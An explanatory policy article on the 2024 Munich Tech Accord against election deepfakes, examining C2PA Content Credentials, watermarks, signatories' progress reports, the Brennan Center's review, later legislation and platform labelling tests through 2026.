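# Content Credentials and the 2024 Munich Tech Accord on election deepfakes

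## What the accord promised and how Content Credentials work

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies signed a voluntary agreement to counter deepfakes in that year's elections. A deepfake is realistic audio, video or imagery made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. The remedies the companies proposed included provenance, which is information about where a piece of media came from and how it was made or changed. They named two examples of the technology. One was the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose signed provenance data is called Content Credentials. The other was SynthID, a Google watermark embedded in the pixels or sound.

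The accord was timed to the many elections held in 2024. Its full text, published by the Munich Security Conference as *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), opens with a count of more than 40 countries and four billion people due to vote that year. *AI Elections Accord* (2024), a notice from LG AI Research, which joined later, gave a higher count of 76 nations. Fakes had already appeared. In *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, Bond (2024) mentioned apparent AI audio that imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary in January, and a recording from Slovakia in which a leading candidate seemed to talk of rigging the vote.

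Among the signatories, OpenAI, Stability AI, Adobe and the voice-cloning firm ElevenLabs make tools that can produce deepfakes. Meta, TikTok, Snap and X run services on which deepfakes can spread, and Google and Microsoft do both. Other signatories included the chip designer Arm and the security firm McAfee. O'Brien and Swenson (2024) pointed out in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* that Midjourney, a popular image generator, was absent. By the end of the year, the Munich Security Conference listed 27 signatories. The seven additions were Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and ZEFR. None was a large social network, and Midjourney still had not signed.

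### What the companies committed to

The accord targets only what its signatories called Deceptive AI Election Content, meaning convincing AI-made audio, video or images that either fake the look, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or misinform people about when, where and how they can vote. The definition excludes written text and cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI by cutting, slowing or miscaptioning real footage. The signatories acknowledged that cheap fakes can serve the same purposes.

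They then set out seven goals: prevention, provenance, detection, responsive protection, evaluation, public awareness and resilience. The provenance goal is to attach signals that identify the origin of content "where appropriate and technically feasible". Eight commitments follow, and four passages in them bear on provenance:

- In 1a the companies undertake to support new technology that identifies realistic AI images or certifies where content came from. This work "could include but is not limited to" classifiers (software that judges from the content whether AI made it), watermarks and signed metadata. C2PA and SynthID appear here, in a bracket, as examples.
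- In 1b they undertake to keep investing in new provenance technology for audio, video and images.
- In 1c they are "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic content that users make with the models the accord covers.
- In 3 they seek to detect deceptive content on their own platforms. This "might include" reading identifiers that AI companies have attached under an open standard. Detection software, content moderation, disclosure by the uploader and reports from the public are the alternatives.

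Clause 1c comes closest to promising that AI output would carry a mark, but a company could honour it by making some progress towards that. Clause 3 is the only commitment under which one company might read another's marks, and doing so is one of several options. No clause requires anyone to adopt C2PA, so a signatory could have kept every commitment to the letter with a classifier, a research budget and a private watermark, without signing any files.

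The companies also did not agree on any metric of progress or arrange an outside audit. The sixth commitment, on transparency, lets each firm choose what it publishes. The accord exempts research models and demos, as well as models meant mainly for business customers. In its launch announcement, the Munich Security Conference (2024) added that the commitments apply only where they are relevant to a company's services. This is sensible for a chip designer, but it also lets each company judge which commitments are relevant. All eight commitments run only "through 2024".

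The accord also does not require platforms to remove anything. Under the fourth commitment, they seek "to appropriately address" the deceptive content they detect, for instance by publishing a policy or adding context. O'Brien and Swenson correctly reported that the companies were not committing to ban or remove deepfakes. The Brennan Center (2024), a US law and policy institute, described the pledges as including removal of deceptive content when needed, which is more than the wording supports. Individual firms could go further. In Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), the company's president, Brad Smith, said it would remove such content from LinkedIn and its gaming network.

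The signatories acknowledged that no single solution or combination of solutions, including metadata, watermarks and classifiers, "can fully mitigate risks" from election deepfakes, and that all parts of society would therefore have to help educate the public.

### First reactions

Most early critics complained that the accord was vague and unenforceable. Bond observed that it largely restated work already under way. The Brennan Center noted that half of the companies had made similar promises to the White House the summer before, and that nobody could tell how well they had kept them. Free Press, a US media advocacy group, was doubtful because Meta, Twitter and YouTube had dropped a total of 17 policies in the year to November 2023, including rules on election misinformation (*Big Tech's Voluntary Accord*, 2024). Lisa Gilbert of the consumer group Public Citizen, in a reaction carried by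 Common Dreams, welcomed the accord but wanted companies to hold back text-to-video tools until adequate safeguards existed.

Josh Lawson, who directed work on AI and elections at the Aspen Institute, told Digiday that the accord did not deal with people who use a jailbroken or open-source model without C2PA (*Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation*, 2024).

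In the accord's defence, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told O'Brien and Swenson that the companies were not trying "to impose a straitjacket on everybody", since each has its own content policies. The two reporters suspected that the loose wording had brought such different companies together. *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, offered a fuller defence. It called the criticisms "valid, but also beside the point" because nobody had a complete solution, and even a perfect one would have come too late for that year's votes.

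That is a fair answer to anyone who wanted binding technical rules before November, but a weaker one on reporting. A company needs no new technology to publish how much AI-made content it has removed or how many people it has working on the problem, and the Brennan Center asked for similar monthly reports. A year later, the Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) attributed much of the difficulty in judging the companies' accounts to this lack of reporting.

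### How a Content Credential works

C2PA was formed in 2021, bringing together the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, from Microsoft and the BBC. Several signatories reported during 2024 that they had begun to use its standard. A picture of a candidate on a stage, made with an image generator, can illustrate how the standard works.

The generator first records what happened in entries called "assertions". C2PA (2025) requires at least two: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a link to the file. A further field marks an action as the work of an AI system. The record may also include the time, place or device. The core standard does not cover the identity of the person involved, partly for privacy, though extensions let a creator add it.

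A hash links the record to the file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, and the slightest change to the file produces a different string. Finding a second file that gives the same string is impossible in practice. The generator puts the picture's hash into the record, hashes the assertions too, and gathers those results into a summary called the "claim".

Next the generator signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that the generator's maker controls. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. A certificate ties the key to a named signer, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities that may issue such certificates. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to recognise a secure site. The generator then embeds the whole bundle, called a manifest, in the picture file.

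To check the picture later, software recalculates its hash, compares it with the recorded one, verifies the signature and checks that the certificate's issuer is on the trust list. If every check passes, the viewer knows that this signer made the record and that neither the record nor the protected part of the file has changed since.

A viewer cannot tell from a valid Content Credential whether the record is honest or whether the picture shows what a caption claims. C2PA says this in its explainer, and *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), says that viewers can rely on the data only as far as they trust the signer. A genuine photograph of one rally, for example, keeps its valid signature when somebody posts it as a photograph of another.

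Even the narrower guarantee sometimes fails. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) tested recent versions of the standard and the software around it. The specification lets a signer leave some parts of a file unprotected so that people can remove private details later. The researchers used this to change the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. The paper also describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid. Unaltered files can also fail the check. An image from a pilot project of the Arizona Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later.

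Those versions are all newer than the accord, and the early standard had weaknesses. According to *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and Australian, Canadian and British partners, checking tools once treated certificates that signers had issued to themselves as trusted. C2PA introduced its official trust list only in January 2024, a month before the accord.

Missing credentials prove very little. Signing is optional, most older equipment cannot do it, and a screenshot is a new file without the old record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, but then warns against assuming that such media is untrustworthy. The NSA and its partners said that absence should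 not automatically lower trust, but they expected that the public might come to treat unsigned media as suspect once signing became common. In an election, that suspicion would help politicians dismiss genuine but unsigned recordings as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

### Marking fakes and vouching for real footage

People use the same signed record to tell viewers that an AI generator made a picture and to let them confirm that real footage came from a particular camera, newsroom or campaign. The second use is the older idea. Young and colleagues recount that Microsoft's researchers first built their prototype to certify news reports, and that disclosure of AI came afterwards.

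Marking AI output works only if the person making a fake uses a tool that signs it and then leaves the signature in place, and a deceiver has every reason to do neither. Vouching depends on people who want to be believed. If a candidate signs every official video, reporters can check a suspicious clip against those videos. The NSA and its partners similarly argue that when somebody signs consistently, a fake without the signature is harder to pass off as theirs. Vouching does not help when a bystander films the candidate on a phone that does not sign.

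Both jobs appear in clause 1a of the accord, but clause 1c, which deals with attaching marks, covers only AI output. Smith announced that Microsoft would offer Content Credentials to political candidates from the following month, a company initiative that the accord did not require.

A watermark is part of the image itself rather than data attached to it. *SynthID-Image* (2025), by Gowal, Bunel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an encoder that makes tiny changes to a finished image and a decoder that later looks for them. Google had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. Such a mark can survive compression and cropping that would strip a manifest, but it holds far less information, and reading it requires the right decoder, which Google then offered only to trusted testers. Detection is also statistical. The researchers compared systems at a setting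 where 0.1 per cent of unmarked images, or 1,000 in every million, trigger a false alarm. They regard perfect security as impossible. The two methods work well together because a watermark can carry a reference number that leads back to a stored copy of the manifest, an arrangement Young and colleagues favour.

### From the tool to the voter

For a mark to inform a voter, four things have to happen in order. The tool signs the item. The file keeps the data through every edit, message and upload. The platform on which the voter sees it reads the data. Then the platform shows the voter something, such as a label or an icon that opens the record. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares that pass each step, out of the items that got that far, then the share that reaches the viewer is

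*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

In a hypothetical example, 1,600 AI-made election images are in circulation and half pass at each of four steps. AI tools sign 800 of them, and 400 still have their data when they arrive on a platform. The platform reads the data in 200 and labels 100, or one in sixteen of the original images. If every AI company signed all its images, the labelled share would only double, to one in eight. Even if 90 per cent passed at each step, about a third of the images would reach viewers without a label.

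The accord addresses signing in clause 1c, reading in clause 3 and showing in the fourth commitment, all in soft terms. It omits the second step. No clause asks platforms to leave provenance data in the files people upload, although C2PA acknowledges that platforms can routinely remove or corrupt it when they resize or recompress an image. Clegg told Bond that AI content "moves across the internet at great speed from one platform to the next", and the data can be lost at each move.

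The invented value of one half for *p*₁ is also too high for deliberate deception. Someone who sets out to deceive can choose a tool that never signs, which makes *p*₁ zero for their images and the product zero whatever the platforms do. Real footage is more likely to pass the first step, because whoever signs it wants the mark to arrive, but it still has to get through the other three.

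## What the companies reported, and who checked

Most of what outsiders know about the signatories' progress along this chain comes from the signatories themselves. Their reports are decent evidence that a feature existed but poor evidence of how often it worked. When LinkedIn reports that an icon now appears on signed images, any member can look for it, and a false claim would soon embarrass the company. But only LinkedIn can count how many posts got the icon, and it has little reason to publish a low number.

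### The September 2024 statements

The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, posted on its website seven months after Munich, contains 14 short statements from signatories about their work. Ten mention C2PA. The other four, from Anthropic, GitHub, LG AI Research and McAfee, cover topics such as usage policies, AI education and a deepfake detector. Amazon, Snap, Stability AI and X posted nothing. The Brennan Center later wrote that less than half of the signatories had reported there, although 14 of 27 is slightly more than half. Counting GitHub and LinkedIn as part of Microsoft, which owns both, would reduce the number to 12.

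The table lists what eight of the companies claimed. None of the 14 companies reported on whether provenance data survives an upload, so the table has no column for it.

| Company | Marking AI output | Reading marks and showing labels | What it did not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attaches C2PA data to all DALL·E 3 images; plans the same for Sora video | No claim | How many images kept the data once they left its services |
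| Google | Puts SynthID in text, audio, images and video from a growing set of tools | Still "exploring" Content Credentials for Search, Ads and YouTube | Any product that read or displayed them |
| Meta | Adds a visible label and a hidden watermark to photorealistic Meta AI images | Has labelled other firms' AI images since May | Which signals it reads; any automatic label for video or audio |
| TikTok | Has begun attaching Content Credentials to TikTok content | Has read them on images and video since May | How many labels came from credentials |
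| LinkedIn | No claim | Shows a "Cr" icon on images and video with C2PA data | How many posts got the icon |
| Microsoft | Uses Content Credentials in Bing Image Creator and other products | Through LinkedIn | How many images it signed |
| Adobe | Signs Firefly images; lets users sign work in Photoshop and Lightroom | Released a video player that displays credentials | How many users choose to sign |
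| ElevenLabs | Offers a public classifier for its own audio | No claim | Any signature or watermark on its audio |

The companies had made the most progress on signing content. OpenAI, which joined C2PA's steering committee in May 2024, attached Content Credentials to every image that DALL·E 3 made or edited, in ChatGPT and for outside developers. It had also trained its systems to refuse requests for pictures of real people. If those refusals worked, most of the images OpenAI signed could not have passed for pictures of a candidate. OpenAI's voice-cloning model had a watermark, but the company had released it only as a small research preview.

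ElevenLabs, which sold voice cloning to the public, had less to report. It belonged to C2PA and called metadata and watermarks essential, but did not claim to attach either to its recordings. It relied on blocking clones of major political figures and on tracing abusive recordings back to the customer's account. Tracing helps investigators afterwards but does not help a voter recognize a cloned voice during a call.

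Google had also joined the steering committee, but it did not claim that any of its products used Content Credentials. YouTube added a label, more prominent on election videos, when uploaders disclosed realistic altered or generated content, but someone trying to fool voters is unlikely to disclose it.

TikTok, LinkedIn and Meta reported reading marks that other companies had attached, which the accord had mentioned only as an option. LinkedIn showed its members the most, since anyone could click the icon and see where an AI image came from. TikTok gave the largest figure, 37 million creators, but it counted people who had used its voluntary labelling tool, so it doesn't measure the use of credentials. Meta labelled other firms' images when it found "industry-shared signals", but for realistic video and audio it relied on the person posting to disclose that it was AI-generated.

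Meta joined the C2PA steering committee in September. The same month, weeks before the US election, it moved the "AI info" label from the post itself into a menu for content that AI tools had only edited, which made the label harder to see. This was reasonable for a photo with a retouched sky, but as Meta worded the change, it would also apply to a photo edited with AI to show a candidate somewhere they had never been.

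Several signatories also reported work on authenticating real footage. Adobe had helped the US party conventions sign official campaign material, Microsoft and Truepic had begun a pilot for campaigns and newsrooms, and Truepic had equipped the Carter Center's observers in Venezuela with a camera tool that signs what it records. Nota, a smaller firm that sells AI tools to newsrooms, had enrolled dozens of broadcasters and newspapers in a system it described as compliant with C2PA.

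In their statements, Adobe reported more than 3,300 members in its Content Authenticity Initiative, and Microsoft reported 4,700 people at its training sessions and 350 million reached by its awareness campaigns outside the United States. These figures measure effort, and no company gave the number of AI-made election images it had signed, recognised or labelled.

### Questions from the Senate

According to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections*, Senator Mark Warner told reporters in May 2024 that it was time for the companies to "show us the beef", and then wrote to the signatories asking for an account of their progress. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time. Dhanaraj Thakur of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wanted to know exactly what the companies were doing and how well it worked.

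The replies partly answered the first half of that. X pointed out that tools for audio and video lagged behind those for images, which fits the September statements, whose specific claims are mostly about images. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, looked for "any number" that would show an impact. Tim Harper, an elections analyst, objected to how heavily the companies relied on provenance. His objection applies most strongly to OpenAI and Adobe, whose signatures cover only the output of their own tools.

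Outside researchers might have supplied the missing evidence, but companies had some control over who could test their systems. OpenAI's usage policy barred people from deliberately bypassing its safeguards without its support, though it ran a network of external testers, who had to apply and follow its rules. More than 350 people from industry, universities and the media had signed an open letter from MIT asking AI companies to protect such research when done in good faith. David Vorhaus, who directed Google's election integrity work, told CyberScoop that the company welcomed outside scrutiny. Microsoft's Dave Leichtman hoped that the Brennan Center would agree after the election that the companies had done a good job.

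Warner tried again before the vote, when he and Senator Amy Klobuchar asked the heads of Meta, X, Alphabet, Twitch and Discord what their companies were doing about impersonation and how many staff worked on election misinformation. Broadband Breakfast reported that the senators wanted answers by 1 October 2024.

### The Brennan Center's review

The Brennan Center published its assessment in February 2025. It drew on three rounds of reporting: the replies to Warner's letter of May 2024, the September statements, and the responses to a request the Center sent to all 27 signatories in December. It found that 85 per cent of the companies had given Warner some information, while only 12 companies answered the Center. Six companies reported in all three rounds: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. On average, companies addressed 66.4 per cent of the eight commitments,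 or a little over five of them. In the replies to Warner, which had no set format, the average was 75 per cent.

For each commitment in each round, the Center gave a company one of three ratings. The top rating meant that the company reported meeting the commitment, and the middle one meant that it reported partly meeting it. The lowest covered both a failure to report and a lack of progress. The Center then combined each company's best ratings from the three rounds into a final set. It excused companies from commitments that did not fit their business. For example, it did not expect Arm, a chip designer, to have a policy on deceptive posts.

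The Brennan Center did not check whether any of the claims were true. Its appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that the reviewers assumed good faith and looked only at what companies wrote and the pages they linked to. Companies that sent no report accounted for 65.5 per cent of the lowest ratings, and companies that sent a report but did not address the commitment in it accounted for the other 34.5 per cent. Every one of the lowest ratings therefore reflects missing information, not a finding that a company failed to do what it said it would.

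Google's ratings depended heavily on how much detail it gave. In September it mentioned its support for media literacy in general terms, and the Center judged that it had partly met the commitment to educate the public. In its reply to Warner, Google described election information panels and a €25 million contribution, and the Center gave it the top rating for the same commitment. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no mechanism, and the Center singled this out as an example of a claim too vague to assess.

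Some companies took part in a round without reporting anything new. The Center published the emails it received. In one, a Google employee answered the question about the accord by referring to the September statement. ElevenLabs sent a link to an update from October. Other replies contained new information. Schrantz (2025), writing for Amazon, disclosed that the company added C2PA metadata to images from its Nova Canvas model and invisible watermarks to images and video. But Amazon had only recently announced those models, so the disclosure has little to do with how it handled the 2024 elections.

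The review therefore measures disclosure, so a company that did little but described it at length could outscore one that did a great deal and wrote nothing. Work on provenance is especially hard to identify from the ratings because the accord listed it alongside classifiers and other methods, and the Center gave the top rating to companies that had completed most of the accord's examples. A platform could ignore Content Credentials altogether and still get the top rating for detection. The review captures performance fairly directly only on the sixth commitment, transparency, because a company that publishes nothing has not been transparent.

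The Center was open about these limits and blamed the accord for many of them. It wanted any future agreement to specify what companies must report and to give the public a way to verify it. Signatories would pay into a common fund for independent audits, under a board of outside experts, and civil society groups would help draft the agreement. The Center also called on journalists and academics to keep watch, and on legislators to require transparency. The audits seem the most valuable of these ideas, but auditors need something to count, and the Center proposed no such measure for provenance. A platform could, for example, report how many uploads arrive with a valid manifest and how many of those it labels.

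### The pledge and the 2026 midterms

The commitments expired at the end of 2024, and no signatory appears to have publicly renewed them. In June 2026, Verified Voting, a US group that works on the security of election technology, called on technology companies to sign a version of the accord for future elections. Its *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) also asked for provenance labels and regular transparency reports. The AI companies set up their own operations for the US midterm elections in November, which Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, described as the return of "an old playbook".

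Sen. Mark Warner had already tried to get firmer promises. His office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) contains a letter he sent in March to 17 companies, including Midjourney, Reddit and Bluesky, which had never signed the accord. He called C2PA and the accord imperfect but counted them among the few meaningful protections in place before the midterms. He asked AI firms to attach content credentials to any media made with their products and to require the same of businesses that resell their tools. He wrote that platforms should screen uploads for credentials and watermarks and help candidates sign their own material.

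This went well beyond the accord, and Warner invited each company to commit publicly to his list. But neither his list nor the accord included keeping credentials in the files people upload, so a platform could check a picture for its credential, remove the credential and pass the picture on.

In August a group of lawmakers led by Representative Kevin Mullin, whose California district includes Meta's headquarters, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the company's approach to the midterms "inadequate", according to the Office of Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026). They objected mainly that Meta had ended its third-party fact-checking programme and now relied on notes written by users. In September 2024, Meta had cited those fact-checkers as part of its progress under the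 accord, explaining that it showed posts lower in people's feeds if the fact-checkers rated them false or altered. The lawmakers also asked how Meta's staff and budget for election integrity compared with 2020 and 2024. Critics of the accord had wanted much the same information from the start.

Senior Democrats sent another letter two weeks before the vote. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* that they wanted social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards. A press release carried by Targeted News Service named four of them: Warner, Senator Alex Padilla and Representatives Jim Himes and Joe Morelle. On 21 October Warner told Virginia reporters about a "fairly testy letter" to 25 technology companies, apparently the same one. "They have hugely failed at this," he said, according to Belmore (2026)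 in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*.

Belmore reported that Warner accused the companies of failing to keep a promise to take down or clearly label AI-generated election fakes. That promise is stricter than anything in the accord, so a company could have broken it and still complied with what it signed. Warner may also have had the companies' own policies in mind, and he was running for re-election, with polling day two weeks away. His charge is good evidence that a leading supporter of the voluntary approach had lost patience with it. It is weaker evidence of how many fakes went unlabelled because, like the companies' reports, it didn't include figures.

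### What the law now requires

The European Union has gone furthest in turning the pledge into a duty. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, with some exceptions. Mills (2026), in *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation*, reported that these obligations began to apply in August 2026, although the European Commission had earlier proposed extra time for generators already on the market. Article 50 requires roughly what the accord's clause 1c encouraged, but it does not make C2PA the required format. Its duties fall on those who build and use AI systems, so whether platforms read and display the marks depends on other rules or the platforms' own choice.

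American law is much patchier. Mills counted more than 30 inconsistent state frameworks for campaigns to navigate, and noted that federal courts had struck down deepfake laws in Montana, California and Hawaii for violating the right to free speech. The latest federal step was another pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six AI developers signed at the White House on 30 September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no federal enforcement mechanism.

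Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that the party will hold subpoena power from 3 January 2027. Instead of only writing letters, its committees could then demand the internal counts of signed, stripped and labelled files that no signatory published in 2024, if the companies kept them.

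## Trials and tests of whether credentials reach the viewer

Without the companies' own counts, the best evidence on whether credentials reach viewers comes from outsiders. Some used the tools during an election, and others posted marked files to social media and recorded what happened to them.

### Election observers in Venezuela

The Carter Center, a US non-profit that observes elections abroad, tested credentialed photography around Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024. Ingo Boltz, who supported the mission, described the pilot in the Electoral Integrity Project's *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions*. Observers often work where the parties distrust each other, and a photograph of a polling station is more convincing if the organisation can prove when and where it was taken.

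The Center put two apps on its observers' work phones, trained the observers to use both and compared the results. One was a commercial app from companies involved in C2PA, and the other was a free, open-source app from the human rights field. Boltz does not name the commercial app's maker, though Truepic reported equipping the mission. The Center decided against special cameras because of their cost, and against tools that sign a picture some time after it is taken, because somebody could alter it before then. Boltz also saw little point in the Center adding its own signature later, because it would persuade only people who already trusted the Center.

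Even with the apps installed, observers often used the phone's ordinary camera, especially when they were in a hurry, though Boltz gives no count. A signing app can be slow to open, and the scene may be over by the time it does. Some apps also need an internet connection or limit the length of a video. The observers were trained and had good reason to want signed pictures, but they still skipped signing, the first step in getting credentials to the viewer.

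None of the apps could sign with the Center's own certificate. The app's maker signed the files instead, so a viewer could learn which app was used but not that a Carter Center observer took the picture. Boltz wanted the Center's name on the files. But the app maker's signature has one advantage with a sceptical audience, because the company is outside the dispute. Ideally, a photograph from a contested count would carry both signatures.

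The team then tried its files on public checking sites and got conflicting results. Some sites showed the wrong location or date, or left them out. Microsoft's and Adobe's sites warned that the open-source app's credentials had an "unknown" origin, because its certificate was not on their approved lists. Boltz expected such warnings to confuse people and cause distrust. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that the C2PA specifications do not guarantee that two conforming checkers will agree, even if they use the same version and trust lists.

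Credentials also disappeared in everyday handling, such as when someone forwarded a picture in a messaging app, though email attachments and cloud storage usually preserved them. Social media was the bigger obstacle, because in September 2024 Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube removed the data from uploaded files. Only LinkedIn and TikTok kept it, and their displays of it were limited. The Center could show full credentials on its own website by adding some code, but only to people who visited the site.

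Boltz also warned that the data could endanger photographers. It can identify a phone and its owner, so an authoritarian government could use signed pictures to find the activists who took them. Anyone photographing abuses would have to set up the app carefully to leave such details out. Platforms that strip metadata therefore give these photographers some protection, but also remove the proof that the pictures are real.

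### Newsrooms and campaigns

The German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute, ran a trial with two news organisations. The Fund's Alliance for Securing Democracy says the Rockefeller Foundation supported the work. Two days before Mexico's vote on 2 June, the German Marshall Fund (2024) announced that the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) was using a Truepic tool to check and sign other people's election photographs, in what it called "a limited test". Obturador, a Mexican photo agency, would use Microsoft's tools on its own photographers' pictures. During 2024 CBC also signed images of the Indian, Canadian and US elections.

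The main product was an online archive of signed pictures, *The 2024 Elections Content Credentials Repository*. According to Truepic's (2025) copy of the announcement, the Fund launched it on 9 January 2025, after all of those elections were over. In the announcement, Obturador's co-director called the tools an effective way to fight false information, but the Fund did not report measuring their effect on an audience. The Fund's earlier figure of more than 28,000 weekly viewers was the size of Obturador's network, and nobody said how many of those viewers saw a credential.

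Unlike the Carter Center, CBC had a certificate in its own name. IPTC, the standards body for the news industry, had arranged for Truepic to issue certificates to established publishers. CBC signed photographs after they were taken, an approach the Center had rejected but one that suits a broadcaster that mainly wants to prove it published a picture. The results were still mixed. IPTC's *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers* lists one signed image, the third in a CBC story about violence in the Mexican election, and a CBC story about India with an older certificate that does not validate. Armstrong (2025), in a presentation on CBC's later system, reported that Adobe's software could not apply the broadcaster's certificate to edited pictures. CBC built its own tool to sign them again.

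Obturador's tools came from a larger Microsoft pilot. Microsoft's *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections* (2024) lists a private web app for adding credentials, a phone app developed with Truepic that signs pictures as the user takes them, and a public website for checking files. US campaigns already had access, and in April 2024 Microsoft opened the free preview to parties in the European Union and newsrooms around the world. Microsoft later presented the preview as part of its pledge to fight deceptive AI in elections, although it had announced the campaign tool three months before the accord (Microsoft, 2023).

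Microsoft promised that people who see valid credentials "can be certain" that the newsroom, campaign or party released the content. The Venezuelan files show why that depends on whose certificate was used to sign the content. Microsoft told Senator Warner in a letter that it expected to hold hundreds of briefings for political groups, with nearly 1,000 participants. There appear to be no published figures on how many campaigns then signed a picture or how many voters checked one.

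Truepic was involved in all three projects. The enthusiastic accounts come from suppliers and their partners. Boltz, who had to make the tools work in the field, was much less satisfied.

### Reading a mark, keeping it and showing it

In the same month that Boltz saw Facebook and Instagram dropping credentials, Adobe's *Authenticity in the age of AI* welcomed Meta as a company that supported them and would use them to help label AI content. Both accounts can be true, because a platform can read an uploaded picture's metadata, record in its own database that the picture came from an AI tool, and then make a smaller display copy without the metadata. The post can then carry an AI label even though the copy people see and save has no credentials attached.

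This works for AI images only while they stay on the platform. If someone saves a labelled picture and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has no credential to read. It does not work for real footage because Meta's labels only concern AI. A signed photograph from a polling station would have lost its record on Instagram and looked like any other picture.

A platform can also read a mark without showing users anything. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, say they look for marks attached during production. Outsiders can test how often users of these platforms then see a label.

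### Label tests in 2025 and 2026

Journalists and academics have tested whether credentials reach viewers by posting AI media themselves. Their results describe platforms one or two years after the 2024 elections, and platforms may have done better or worse in 2024. There is less evidence from that year. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study by DiResta and Goldstein from early 2024, which found no platform labels on 120 popular Facebook pages that posted many AI images, probably because Meta had not yet started labelling. It also mentions small audits around elections from 2024 onwards, in which the research group AI Forensics found most AI-made posts unlabelled.

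The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes the simplest test. The reporters made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real. The disclosure was in a description that viewers had to open, and it did not mention AI. No platform kept the credentials. LinkedIn and TikTok had preserved such data when Boltz wrote, so either they had changed their systems or they treated this video differently. One video is not enough to estimate how often platforms remove credentials, but the test shows that a file from OpenAI, a leading member of C2PA, could lose them on all eight platforms.

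Indicator used a much larger sample. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts on five platforms and found labels on 169. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. A second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but results still varied with the tool, the platform and the upload device.

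Some of the failures came from companies using different marks. IPTC explained that Meta AI identified its images through a standard metadata field outside C2PA. Instagram recognised some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest detected OpenAI's C2PA data but missed Google's. A company can therefore mark its images and a platform can read marks, roughly as the accord suggested, without the viewer seeing a label.

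In the newest test, on 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues posted 17 realistic images and videos made with ten AI tools, all showing a person walking down a street, and checked for labels after 24 hours.

| Test | Material | Platforms | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video | Eight | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts with AI images and videos | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 of 516 (33%); the best, Pinterest, 55% |
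| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos from three companies' tools | The same five | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 (14%) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten tools, in 59 uploads | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 36 of 59 (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 |

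Labelling has probably improved, but nobody can measure the improvement as precisely as the table implies. Instagram's figure rose from 14 to 82 per cent in six months, but the two tests used different tools and very different sample sizes, and the later one covered one account on one day.

All four platforms labelled every file from Google's Gemini. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the OpenAI files the researchers posted there, although those files had C2PA data and both platforms say they read it. TikTok had announced only that July that it was taking a seat on C2PA's steering committee (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). Instagram and YouTube each labelled a file from the video company Luma that had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark. They must have recognised it some other way, so the number of labelled files does not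 measure only how well platforms read provenance data. YouTube had introduced its own detection system in May.

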